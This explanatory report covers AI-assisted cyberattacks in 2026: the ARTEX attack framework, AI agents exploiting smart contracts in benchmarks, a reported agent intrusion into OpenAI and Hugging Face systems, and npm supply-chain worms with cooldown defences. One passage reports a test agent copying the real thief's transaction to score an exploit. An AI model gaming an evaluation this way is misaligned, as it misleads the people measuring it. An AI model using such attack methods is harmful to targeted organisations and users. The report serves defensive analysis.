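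In its warning of 5 December, the FBI described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to "largely automated" attacks. It referred to campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The FBI used the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because an executive order by President Trump requires it, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The term does not mean that the attackers had an unusually advanced model. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

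The FBI's earlier alert, about ARTEX, is more specific. Criminals used the program in attacks on South Korean financial institutions to steal personal information about some 67,000 people. Another attack affected customers of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. The alert does not give the number of successful attempts.

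It also contains the best support so far for Philip Martin's timing. Within six months of his forecast, the FBI cited some intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access "in under three hours". That interval includes preparation, the break-in and the step to higher privileges, which is nearly everything that took weeks in his 2019 example, apart from the theft.

The comparison with 2019 is still uneven, because the attackers then had to win the trust of employees at a well-defended company. A group that tries many organisations and enters whichever one has left something open can be quick because it skips difficult targets. "Some intrusions" also refers to the fastest ones, and the FBI gives no average and no figure for people working without AI. CrowdStrike's breakout times show that criminals were already fast after breaking in.

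The sharpest rise in a published count comes from Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers reported breaches whether or not AI was involved, and nobody has published the share in which investigators found an AI tool.

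One attack can also lead to many reports. If a criminal breaks into one supplier that stores data for a hundred companies, all hundred may have to report a breach. The ConnectWise case shows how far a single attack can reach. Japan's figure could therefore reflect hundreds of separate break-ins or a much smaller number at companies with many customers.

### Old weaknesses and ordinary tools

The NCSC qualified its report of a rise. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents used common hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents also made a lot of noise on the network, which makes them easy to detect. Organisations could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen by following established good practice.

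CISA agrees on the first two points, writing that the frameworks change neither the attackers' methods nor the vulnerabilities they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany likewise describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. An earlier NCSC forecast for the period to 2027 similarly predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, and that most groups would adapt commercial and open-source models.

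The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly exploited known flaws, using models well behind the frontier. They did not have to wait a year or two for hardware prices to fall. The rise therefore did not happen the way Philip Martin described, through a fall in the price of finding unknown flaws.

Philip Martin was also thinking of well-resourced groups, whereas the FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. With ARTEX, an unskilled criminal can do what used to require a competent one, but not what Mythos did to FreeBSD. The attacks Martin feared most, which exploit previously unknown flaws at machine speed, are still largely missing from the agencies' reports.

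The NCSC says the frameworks still provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. Many organisations have been safe partly because nobody bothered to look at them closely. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might have lain unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Old weaknesses like this are now more likely to be exploited in any given month.

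The noise gives defenders an advantage, and it fits Irregular's tests, in which evasion had improved less than any other skill. It is uncertain how long that advantage will last, because the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. Noise also helps only companies that have someone monitoring for it. At the Argentine healthcare organisation, the agent was able to search for 90 minutes before it got in.

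"Nearly all preventable" is the most reassuring of the qualifications and the easiest to misread. It means that an individual organisation can protect itself without buying anything unusual, but not that organisations will do so. The same precautions could have prevented many earlier break-ins, but organisations often didn't take them.

### Other explanations for the rise

Reports of AI attacks could increase without many more attacks taking place, possibly because investigators have become better at recognising them. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI told security teams what ARTEX activity looks like, and the NCSC published its post eleven days later. An incident that a company would have recorded as ordinary automated scanning in September could count as an AI attack in November.

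AI-driven scanning can easily be confused with the large volume of ordinary scanning. Hutchins estimates that a bare server connected to the internet would receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day, some of them still from WannaCry. Nearly all of this kind of activity predates generative AI.

Reported attacks also probably overstate AI's share, as long as agents are noisier than people and so easier to detect. As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders notice and report eight in ten attacks by AI agents but only four in ten by careful people. If each kind makes up half of all attacks, AI attacks will account for two thirds of those reported.

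Some of those who report attacks have reasons to mention AI. Vendors sell protection against AI attacks, as Hutchins points out. A victim may find it less embarrassing to admit to an AI attack than to a known flaw left unfixed, although the NCSC's findings suggest that attacks often involve both. The technology outages of November 2026 added to the alarm, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults, according to Skinner. Greig lists cyber incidents at several US government departments that autumn, but they may not all have been AI attacks, since CISA has not identified which ones involved a framework.

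A single large campaign could also account for much of the American rise. In early December, the New York Times reported that US officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX in the recent attacks on government systems. Beijing rejected the accusation, according to InternetUA's *ФБР* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If the officials are right, those attacks are weaker evidence that ordinary criminals have taken up cheap AI, because a state could have paid skilled people to do the same work. But the FBI has found "a variety of malicious cyber actors" using ARTEX, and the thefts from South Korean financial institutions were for money.

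Better recognition and biased reporting probably explain part of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. CISA found the frameworks in incidents it was responding to, not in news reports. The tools are also new. ARTEX was not public before July, so attacks using it must have started from zero.

The developer took the original ARTEX down from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, according to the FBI's alert. A later count, covering 1 June to 24 November, found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown, so removing the original clearly did not stop people from getting copies. ThreatRoundup notes that some of these consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and an exposed console does not necessarily mean that an attack took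 place.

AI attacks can increase from a very low level and still be a small minority of all attacks. Hutchins called them extremely rare and CISA calls them numerous, and both could be correct. A few hundred serious incidents would be a lot for the agency that has to respond to them, but a tiny share of the world's break-ins. Measuring how common they are would require taking a large set of intrusions, selected without regard to AI, and publishing the share in which an agent carried out most of the attack. Incident-response companies such as Mandiant are in the best position to do this because they investigate many break-ins of every kind. Mandiant's last annual review covered 2025, which ended more than six months before ARTEX appeared.

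## Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

Attackers and defenders can use much the same models. The rise in AI attacks in the autumn of 2026 doesn't show which side gains more from these models, because defenders spent the same months using AI to find and repair flaws.

Philip Martin writes that security is "in large part, a context problem", so if both sides have the same model, the side that knows the system better will get more out of it. On private systems, that is usually the defenders. When the code is public, defenders lose that advantage, and finding the bugs first becomes "a race of model capability and focus".

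Knowing its systems well gives a company no such advantage if it never points a model at them.

### A race over one flaw

Finding a flaw is only the start of the work for either side. The defender also has to write a fix and get it installed, and the attacker has to build an exploit. If both start looking on the same day, a flaw is safely closed when

**defender's time to find + fix + install < attacker's time to find + exploit**

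The figures below are invented for illustration. The two cases differ only in how long the attacker needs to find the flaw.

| Days needed | Public code | Private code |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Defender writes the fix | 2 | 2 |
| Users install it | 30 | 30 |
| **Defender's total** | **33** | **33** |
| Attacker finds the flaw | 1 | 60 |
| Attacker builds the exploit | 1 | 1 |
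| **Attacker's total** | **2** | **61** |
| Result | 31 days of exposure | Closed 28 days ahead |

Installation takes 30 of the defender's 33 days, so a model that found the flaw instantly would reduce the exposure in public code only from 31 days to 30. In private code, the defender stays ahead as long as the attacker's search takes more than 32 days. AI can shorten that search too, so this protection could disappear even if the code stays private.

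Finding a flaw in open-source software first gives defenders only a limited advantage, because the published fix shows attackers where to look. Suppose an attacker who would never have found the flaw alone reads a fix published on day 3 and has an exploit on day 4. The last users to install the fix, on day 33, are exposed for 29 days.

The inequality describes a single flaw, and real software has many. If a defender has a 99% chance of closing each of 100 flaws in time, and the chances are independent, the chance of closing all of them is only 37%. Blockport's *AI Agents Speed Up DeFi Exploits; Teams Harden Protocols* quotes Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the smart contract auditor OpenZeppelin, making this argument about crypto: "Defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit". The argument applies better to smart contracts, where a single flaw can give direct access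 to the money, than to company networks, where an intruder often needs several flaws in a row and can trip an alarm at each step.

### Decentralised finance as a test

In decentralised finance, or DeFi, people trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrencies through smart contracts instead of a bank or broker. The sector was worth about $130 billion in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*. A bank can block a suspicious transfer, but blockchain transfers usually can't be reversed.

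Defenders are at a disadvantage in DeFi because attackers can read the code, which shortens their search for flaws, and because many contracts cannot be changed after release, which may make it impossible to install a fix. Martin told Fortune (2023) that securing these "massive, immutable, interrelated smart contracts" was like asking a programmer in 1970 to write secure code.

Developers can plan for repairs to a smart contract by having customers use a fixed contract, called a proxy, that passes their instructions to a second contract, which the developers can replace. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 past thefts from smart contracts, only 153 of which involved a contract with a proxy. In the other 388, or 72%, the developers could not have repaired the contract even if they had found the flaw sooner. They could only have paused the contract, if it had been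 built to allow that, or moved the money out before a thief did.

For 116 of the 541 contracts, the developers had published no source code, so an attacker had only the machine code to work from. Thieves robbed these contracts anyway, but the collection includes only robbed contracts, so it can't show whether withholding the source made theft less likely.

### The thefts of April 2026

On 1 April 2026, thieves took $285 million from Drift Protocol, an exchange for crypto derivatives. On 18 April, others took $292 million from KelpDAO through a bridge, software that connects different blockchains. The two thefts made up 76% of the money stolen in crypto hacks in the first four months of the year, according to *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) by TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency. TRM Labs attributes them to two different North Korean groups.

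TRM investigator Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst, said he "highly" suspected that the North Koreans had used AI to engineer both. He cited the jump in sophistication, saying, "This is all stuff North Korea never used to do." The country's hackers had traditionally stolen the private keys that control an account, a much simpler crime. TRM Labs is more cautious in its report, writing only that its analysts have "begun to speculate" about AI in the groups' research and social engineering.

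These are thin grounds, because a group can also become more sophisticated by practising or recruiting better people. Neither account cites a record of the attackers' exchanges with a model or any files from their computers. The Miami Herald reports that investigators generally infer AI use from an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target was to identify. It also reports that there was no evidence the hackers had access to Mythos.

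The Drift theft took months to prepare, whether or not AI helped. During that time, the attackers posed as a trading firm and got to know people at Drift, partly by meeting them in person, which AI could not do for them. They began setting up on the blockchain three weeks before the theft, then made the 31 final withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

The thefts are also a poor test of Martin's principle, because neither was mainly a race to find a mistake in public contract code. At Drift, the attackers tricked people with signing authority into approving transactions in advance, and got the system to accept as collateral a worthless token they had created. At KelpDAO, the attackers tampered with two internal computers, which were private systems of the kind where defenders are supposed to have the advantage. The computers supplied data to the bridge's only verifier, which then approved a fraudulent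 transfer.

Five days before the theft, Drift's managers had also given up the waiting period between approving a change and carrying it out, when they moved to a new approval arrangement. A waiting period makes a theft take longer and gives someone a chance to notice it, although it can't repair anything. Some parts of DeFi do have people who can intervene. After the KelpDAO theft, the council that oversees Arbitrum, one of the blockchains involved, froze about $75 million of the proceeds.

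The smaller thefts that month better fit a race to find flaws in public code. Blockport counts 28 reported hacks in April, with losses of $635 million. Without Drift and KelpDAO, there were 26 hacks with losses of about $58 million, an average of a little over $2 million each. The number of DeFi exploits had almost doubled since March, to a record. The experts in the Miami Herald thought widely available AI models were probably helping criminals scan for weaknesses, but they also treated the sudden rise as a sign of AI use, and the rise alone can't prove that AI caused it.

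### What AI agents can do to a smart contract

Researchers can test AI on smart contracts more precisely than on most software. They copy a blockchain as it stood just before a real theft, let an AI agent attack the copy, and count how much simulated money the agent steals.

In a late 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten AI models 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. At least one model produced a working exploit for 207 of them, though some of these thefts may have been in the models' training data. Among the contracts robbed too recently for that, three models together exploited 19, or about 56%, for $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the money, so the total depends heavily on which contracts were in the set.

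They then tried 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new vulnerabilities, worth a total of $3,694 in simulated revenue. One of them, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run, or $1.22 per contract, for an average profit of $109 per exploit.

One of the flaws let anyone collect trading fees that belonged to somebody else. The researchers discovered it first but found no way to contact the developer, who could have acted on the discovery. Four days later, an attacker who had found the flaw independently took about $1,000. In the other case, the developers did not answer, but an anonymous volunteer removed the money and returned it to its owners.

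Later tests disagree about how good the agents are. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). It uses flaws that auditors found in public contests. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, suspected that many of the contest reports were in the models' training data, so they tested the models on 22 thefts from after the models' release. Park and Gleason, in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, chose 20 past thefts in which the attacker had manipulated a price. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, ran Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. The EVMbench scores below come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

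| Test | Best at finding | Best at exploiting | Best at fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, in The Decoder | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Park and Gleason | Found the flaw even when the exploit failed | 10% unaided, 70% with guidance | Not tested |
| Peng and colleagues | 65% | None | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not scored separately | 100%, with eight tries each | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

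The sharpest conflict is between Peng's zero and Cheng's 100%. The model explains part of the difference, since only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, taking $35 million. But Anthropic's next best model still took about $20 million, so the test conditions must matter too. In the original version of Anthropic's test, the agent started with the source code and a large simulated balance. Peng's agents had to collect information from the copied blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed themselves.

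Small details of a test can greatly change its result. Park and Gleason's agent at first exploited 10 of the 20 contracts, but they noticed that it was looking up the real thief's transaction and copying it. Once it could no longer do this, it exploited only two. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

The scores within a row aren't directly comparable either, because Huang's agents got different amounts of help with each task. They got no hints for finding a flaw. For the exploit, they were told which function was faulty and the type of error, and for the repair they were also shown the real attack. Repair had the lowest score even though the agents got the most help with it.

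The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them helps defenders, because a defender can repair a flaw without building an exploit, while a thief needs one that works. Park and Gleason's agent sometimes worked out the right attack and then dropped it because it had underestimated the profit. An agent like that is much more useful to an auditor than to a criminal. Mythos Preview's result of 12 out of 12 suggests that the defenders' advantage was already shrinking among the most advanced models by May, though free models still lag more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

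### Who can afford to search

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) found that a discovery is also worth more to an attacker than to a defender. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, an attacker who scans them all breaks even when a typical exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender doing the same breaks even only when it is worth $60,000.

A tenfold gap would arise if, for instance, people who report flaws received a tenth of the sum at risk while thieves kept all of it. In Xiao's figures, GPT-5's two finds cost $1,738 each and were worth $1,847 on average. A thief would have made $109 per flaw, while someone who reported it for a 10% reward would have received $185, for a net loss of more than $1,500.

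This calculation applies to outsiders who search thousands of strangers' contracts. A contract's owner has only one to check, and at Xiao's price could have an agent examine it a hundred times for $122. That is trivial for a contract that holds millions, and it lets the owner search much more thoroughly than a criminal who spreads his budget over the whole market. The owner's advantage is smaller for the most valuable contracts, because some thieves will concentrate on those too. Abandoned and neglected contracts have the least protection, since outsiders have little financial reason to look after them.

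Gervais and Zhou also simulated past attacks and found that detecting a flaw immediately gave an 86% to 89% chance of success, while a week's delay reduced it to between 6% and 21%. An owner who checks once before launch and again a year later could find a flaw too late.

### How long private systems stay unfamiliar

DeFi tests only the half of Martin's principle about public code. His claim about private systems depends on attackers needing a long time to learn what defenders already know, but AI agents are getting better at learning it.

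GPT-6.2 Astra had to acquire the context by exploring Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, and its median run still took only 15.4 hours. A real company's network would probably take longer to learn, because it is larger and has people defending it. But in the illustrative race above, a private system loses its protection when the attacker's search takes less than 32 days, and 15.4 hours is far less than that.

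Brockman describes a real case in which a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with leaked login details. Both companies presumably knew their own systems far better than the agents did at the start.

Xiao and colleagues expect open-source code to face automated scrutiny first, but they doubt that proprietary software will escape it for long, because agents are getting better at reverse-engineering compiled programs.

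Defenders can also know less about their own systems than Martin implies. A company may own all its logs and code, but the engineer who understood an old system may have left, and nobody may remember that a server exists. Brockman writes that every company's "tech debt", the old and hastily built parts of its systems, hides significant flaws. A model can't use context that nobody has collected for it. An attacker's agent that scans everything visible from outside may well find the forgotten server before the company's own tools do.

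Martin's principle still holds in these cases, since an attacker who lacks context has to spend time and risk detection to get it. This suggests that keeping a system private delays an attacker, but how long depends on the attacker's AI model, and companies can't count on the delay staying the same from year to year.

### Armstrong's argument for defenders

Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, thinks AI will favour defenders because they can catch flaws before releasing the software. This is the best case for defenders under the inequality, because users have no patch to install and attackers never get a chance to look for the flaw. Even DeFi developers can do this, since a contract can be changed until it goes live.

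Coinbase says that dedicated AI agents review every line of its code before deployment, according to EconoTimes. Armstrong wrote on 7 November that every change still gets human review and security checks, as reported in EconoTimes' *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Uses Personal Dashboard to Review AI Agent Work* (2026). Martin had written in May that the company also uses AI to simulate attacks on its own systems and to strengthen its infrastructure. These statements show that a large target has adopted AI for security work, but they don't include counts of flaws caught, flaws missed or false alarms, so they don't show how well it works.

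Peng and colleagues found that the best agent detected 47.5% of the smart contract flaws in EVMbench, so a developer who relied on it alone would have released code with more than half of them still in it. The test also did not penalise false alarms, which take reviewers time to check. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter, followed by human auditors.

Still, missing half the flaws may be less dangerous than it sounds. If the attacker has the same model, many of the flaws that the defender's review missed will be hard for him to find too. The danger depends on how many of those missed flaws he can find, and he can improve his odds by making more attempts or waiting for a better model.

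Attackers can wait for better models, which is a serious problem for contracts that nobody can change. If developers review a contract before deploying it in 2026, they can fix the flaws that 2026 models can find. But the contract may still hold money in 2028, when a thief can use a much stronger model to find flaws that the developers can no longer fix. Owners of ordinary software can avoid this by continuing to review and fix it, which fits Martin's advice not to treat any one model release as the problem to solve.

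Armstrong's argument is also mainly about new code that a company writes itself. It barely covers the old software the company already runs, and reviewing its own code won't catch a malicious release of someone else's library unless the reviewers check that too. In the same interview, he told companies to assume that malware may reach their employees, so he evidently does not expect careful review to keep every intruder out.

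### Chismon's argument for attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, took the opposite view in September 2026, arguing that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", as Alexander Martin reported. He started from software security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are always technical, while defenders' are always political.

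An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its controller, and it can usually try something else if it fails. AI agents are good at tasks like this. A defender's agent often has no such signal, since a week without a break-in may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad update can cut off remote access for all staff and a badly chosen firewall rule can stop the business from operating. Someone has to weigh the risk and take responsibility for the result, which takes time even if the model produced the fix quickly. Chismon said some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a failed defensive action that does the same.

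In Huang and colleagues' repair test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the original attack in 93 of 94 cases, but only one of those patches also let through all the legitimate transactions used to check it. GPT-5.5 did better overall. Its patches blocked the attack while preserving normal use in 23% of cases, although they blocked the attack in only 48%. Installing such patches automatically would often have caused an outage.

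The same test shows where Chismon's argument is weaker. Huang's team could clearly define a successful repair as one that stops the attack and keeps the old legitimate transactions working. With good tests, repairing code can therefore give an agent the kind of feedback Chismon says defenders lack. Searching one's own code for flaws also gives a clear signal, and causes no outage if done on a copy. His argument is strongest for changes to a running network, where nobody can replay a year of the company's business to see what breaks.

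He limits his claim to the present. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts, and judging each proposed automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

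Armstrong and Chismon disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are discussing different kinds of software. Armstrong is talking about software that its developers can still change freely. Chismon is thinking of old systems that organisations have to keep running while they repair them, and most companies have far more of these than recently written code.

### Record numbers of fixes

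The best evidence that AI helps defenders is the record rate of software fixes that Alexander Martin reported in September. Defenders were evidently fixing the problems AI found, not just listing them.

AI is starting to help with the repairs themselves. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google introduces CodeMender, an agent that automatically improves code security, and says it expects AI to give defenders a "decisive advantage". Google sells both AI and security services, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat. In UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the British government's testers and the NCSC also see opportunities for defenders, including using AI to harden their systems.

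All this fixing will reduce the number of flaws only if new ones appear more slowly than developers fix them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers fix 100 a month, and new code adds 50 a month. The flaws will be gone in 20 months. But if the developers use AI to write code faster and add 100 flaws a month, the total will never fall.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes what would happen if defenders could find flaws in old software but not reliably patch them. Attackers would then concentrate on that software. Defenders might use AI to examine incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach it, which would reduce the damage without fixing the flaws.

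Releasing a record number of fixes also does not mean that a record number are installed. In the illustrative race, the fix was ready on day 3, but the exposure lasted until day 33. In nearly all the autumn attacks that the NCSC described, defenders lost because they had not applied an available remedy, not because the attacker's model was better at finding flaws. Searching for new flaws faster would not have changed that.

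## Attacks through software libraries, and the waiting period as a defence

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. For common jobs, such as sending a request to a website, they use a *library*, ready-made code that somebody else maintains. They usually download it as a *package* from a public *registry*. The main registry for the programming language JavaScript is npm, and the main one for Python is PyPI.

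Libraries use other libraries. If a company's developers choose 20 packages and each brings in 15 more, with no overlap, the program contains 320 packages. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts the real number for JavaScript programs at hundreds or thousands, most of which the developers never review. Most npm packages have a single maintainer or a small team, so the company is trusting hundreds of strangers to write careful code and protect their passwords.

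npm makes a new release available worldwide within seconds, whether the maintainer uploaded it or a thief who had taken over the maintainer's account did. Many companies have servers that automatically download the latest compatible packages whenever they assemble a program. Malicious code that runs during installation can steal passwords from such a server before anyone has used the finished program. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

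### Accidental flaws and malicious releases

Martin writes in *Fortune* that open-source code is "available for review by attacker and defender alike", and he calls this kind of risk a supply chain attack. This combines two dangers that need different defences.

A library written in good faith can still contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. An attacker who finds the flaw uses it against the companies whose programs contain the library, without changing the library. In a malicious release, the attacker instead gains control of the library and adds harmful code, which the victims' own update tools then deliver.

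AI's ability to find flaws in open code makes flawed libraries more dangerous, but it matters less for malicious releases, which usually start with a stolen password or access key. The remedies also conflict, because companies should replace a flawed version as soon as a fix is available but be slow to accept a new version that could be malicious.

Martin's evidence is the OpenBSD bug, which was an accidental flaw, but his two remedies, version pinning and a cool-down period, mainly protect against malicious releases. Datadog points out that waiting before installing new releases does not protect against accidental flaws in old ones.

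### Axios, Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a web-request library downloaded more than 100 million times a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that these versions brought in a second package that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that installed them. The malicious versions went undetected for about three hours.

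By then, at least 895 public projects had switched to a malicious version, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. GitGuardian could still examine 527 of them later, and 313 of those had accepted the change without the usual step in which a colleague can review it. The count leaves out private company code, so the real total was probably higher. But a project that switched versions did not necessarily run the malware.

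Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) explains how such worms work. The attacker has to infect only the first package. When a developer installs it, the worm searches the computer for login details. If it finds a key for publishing on npm, it releases infected versions of every package that the key controls, and it spreads further when other people install those.

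The Shai-Hulud worm struck twice in the autumn of 2025. Together, those two outbreaks and an earlier attack called s1ngularity compromised more than 1,300 npm packages. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed five malicious releases of two packages infected by the worm. All five had disappeared from npm within a day.

A similar worm, ChainDrop, appeared in August 2026. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. The security company Aikido found more than 1,300 infected packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the affected packages have two billion installs a month. Nearly all of those installs belong to three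 packages, which together have about 450 million downloads a week. These figures measure the packages' normal traffic, much of it automatic downloads by servers, not the number of infected computers.

ChainDrop began with keyv, a data-storage library. The attackers got into the automated process that keyv's developers use to publish releases, so the malicious version carried the project's normal proof of origin and would have passed a user's check of that proof.

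None of these accounts shows that AI found the way in or ran the attack. In the clearest examples, the malware exploited AI tools. ChainDrop hid in the settings of the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to stay on the computer. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that malware in an earlier attack tried to use AI tools on victims' machines to explore those machines, and calls this a first for supply chain attacks. The attackers may also have used AI to write the worms or the emails that stole the passwords, but that would leave little trace. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that AI appeared in 8% of all the incidents Rapid7 tracked from July to September 2026.

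### Whether such attacks became "much more common"

Martin predicted in May that supply chain attacks would become "much more common". The largest published counts come from Sonatype, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, and they vary widely from quarter to quarter. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports 394,877 new malicious packages in the last quarter of 2025, but Sonatype (2026) reports only 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* shows the running total rising from about 1.35 million to more than 1.8 million in the second quarter, which implies roughly 450,000 new packages, about 20 times as many as in the first.

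This is weak evidence for the prediction. The second quarter was nearly two-thirds over when Martin wrote, and a single automated campaign can dominate the count, as happened at the end of 2025. Most of these packages are also new uploads that few people would install, while Martin was warning about libraries that companies already depend on. Sonatype itself cautions against judging the risk by volume.

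GitHub, which owns npm, provides a steadier count. Its paper *The case for a cooldown* reports that GitHub's database added more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, up about 5% from roughly 6,200 the year before. This is a useful baseline, but the data stop just as the period covered by the prediction starts.

Santos-Grueiro counted only established packages that attackers had taken over, which is closer to what Martin meant. The study found 1,654 between April 2023 and September 2026, but they came from 33 incidents, because a worm can infect hundreds of packages at once. The number of packages therefore mostly measures how far a few worms spread. The study does not give separate totals for the months before and after May 2026.

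Counting well-known attacks gives a rough comparison. There were at least six from September 2025 to March 2026: the poisoning of the popular packages chalk and debug using a maintainer's stolen password, two Shai-Hulud outbreaks, and the attacks on axios, LiteLLM and Trivy. There were at least four from June to September 2026. A new form of Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages in June, and ChainDrop followed in August. In September, an older Shai-Hulud program reappeared in four npm releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*), and another worm spread through npm and PyPI at the same time (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*).

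Six attacks in seven months and four in four months are similar rates, given how small the numbers are and how much they depend on which attacks made the news. Such attacks were already common when Martin wrote, and they have continued. So far there is no good evidence that they became much more common after May.

### Version pinning

Developers usually specify which versions of a library their program may use. If they give a range, such as any compatible version from 1.0.0 upwards, the installer can choose a new release automatically. *Version pinning* means naming one exact version, such as 3.2.2, which the program uses until somebody changes the number.

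If a company pins only the 20 packages it chose, the versions of the other 300 can still change, because each library can set its own version ranges. To fix those versions too, developers use a *lock file*, which records the exact version of every package in the program.

A project that had pinned an older version of axios and not updated it was safe on 31 March. But a project that leaves all its versions unchanged for years also keeps every flaw discovered in them since. Most teams therefore update their pinned versions regularly, often with a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot, which looks for new versions and proposes them to the developers. If the tool proposes each release as soon as it appears, it can replace a safe version with a malicious one within minutes.

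Pinning also fails if an attacker can change what a version name refers to. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, a group called TeamPCP did this to Trivy, a security scanner, in March 2026 by overwriting existing versions. Projects pinned to an old version could then receive the attackers' code. A waiting period might not have helped either, since the overwritten versions would have looked old.

### The cool-down period

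With a cool-down period, a team sets a minimum age for new releases, such as seven days. The installer or update tool ignores any younger release and takes the newest one that is old enough. This protects the team if someone detects a malicious release and the registry removes it before the wait ends.

The axios attack shows how much time a wait would have left. The times below combine the accounts of GitGuardian, Datadog and *Dependency cooldowns*.

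| Time since release | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker uploads the first malicious version at 00:20 |
| 5 minutes | Dependabot switches the first public project to it |
| 39 minutes | The attacker has also poisoned an older line of axios |
| About 3 hours | Someone discovers the attack, and npm soon removes both versions |
| 12 hours | A project with a 12-hour wait could first have installed the malicious version, but it is gone |
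| 3 days | A project with a three-day wait could first have installed it |
| 7 days | A project with a seven-day wait could first have installed it |

Even a 12-hour wait would have been enough, because it would have ended about nine hours after the discovery. The longer waits would have made no difference in this case, but they would protect against an attack that took two days to discover.

Santos-Grueiro tested waits of different lengths on 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, in which attackers used stolen login details to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. Half the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The five that outlasted one day came from two attacks, so a one-day wait would have completely stopped the other ten. No release with a known removal time stayed online for more than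 two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

The security engineer William Woodruff examined a smaller collection of ten attacks and found a less favourable result. Eight lasted under a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub reviewed 21 attacks and concluded that a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones.

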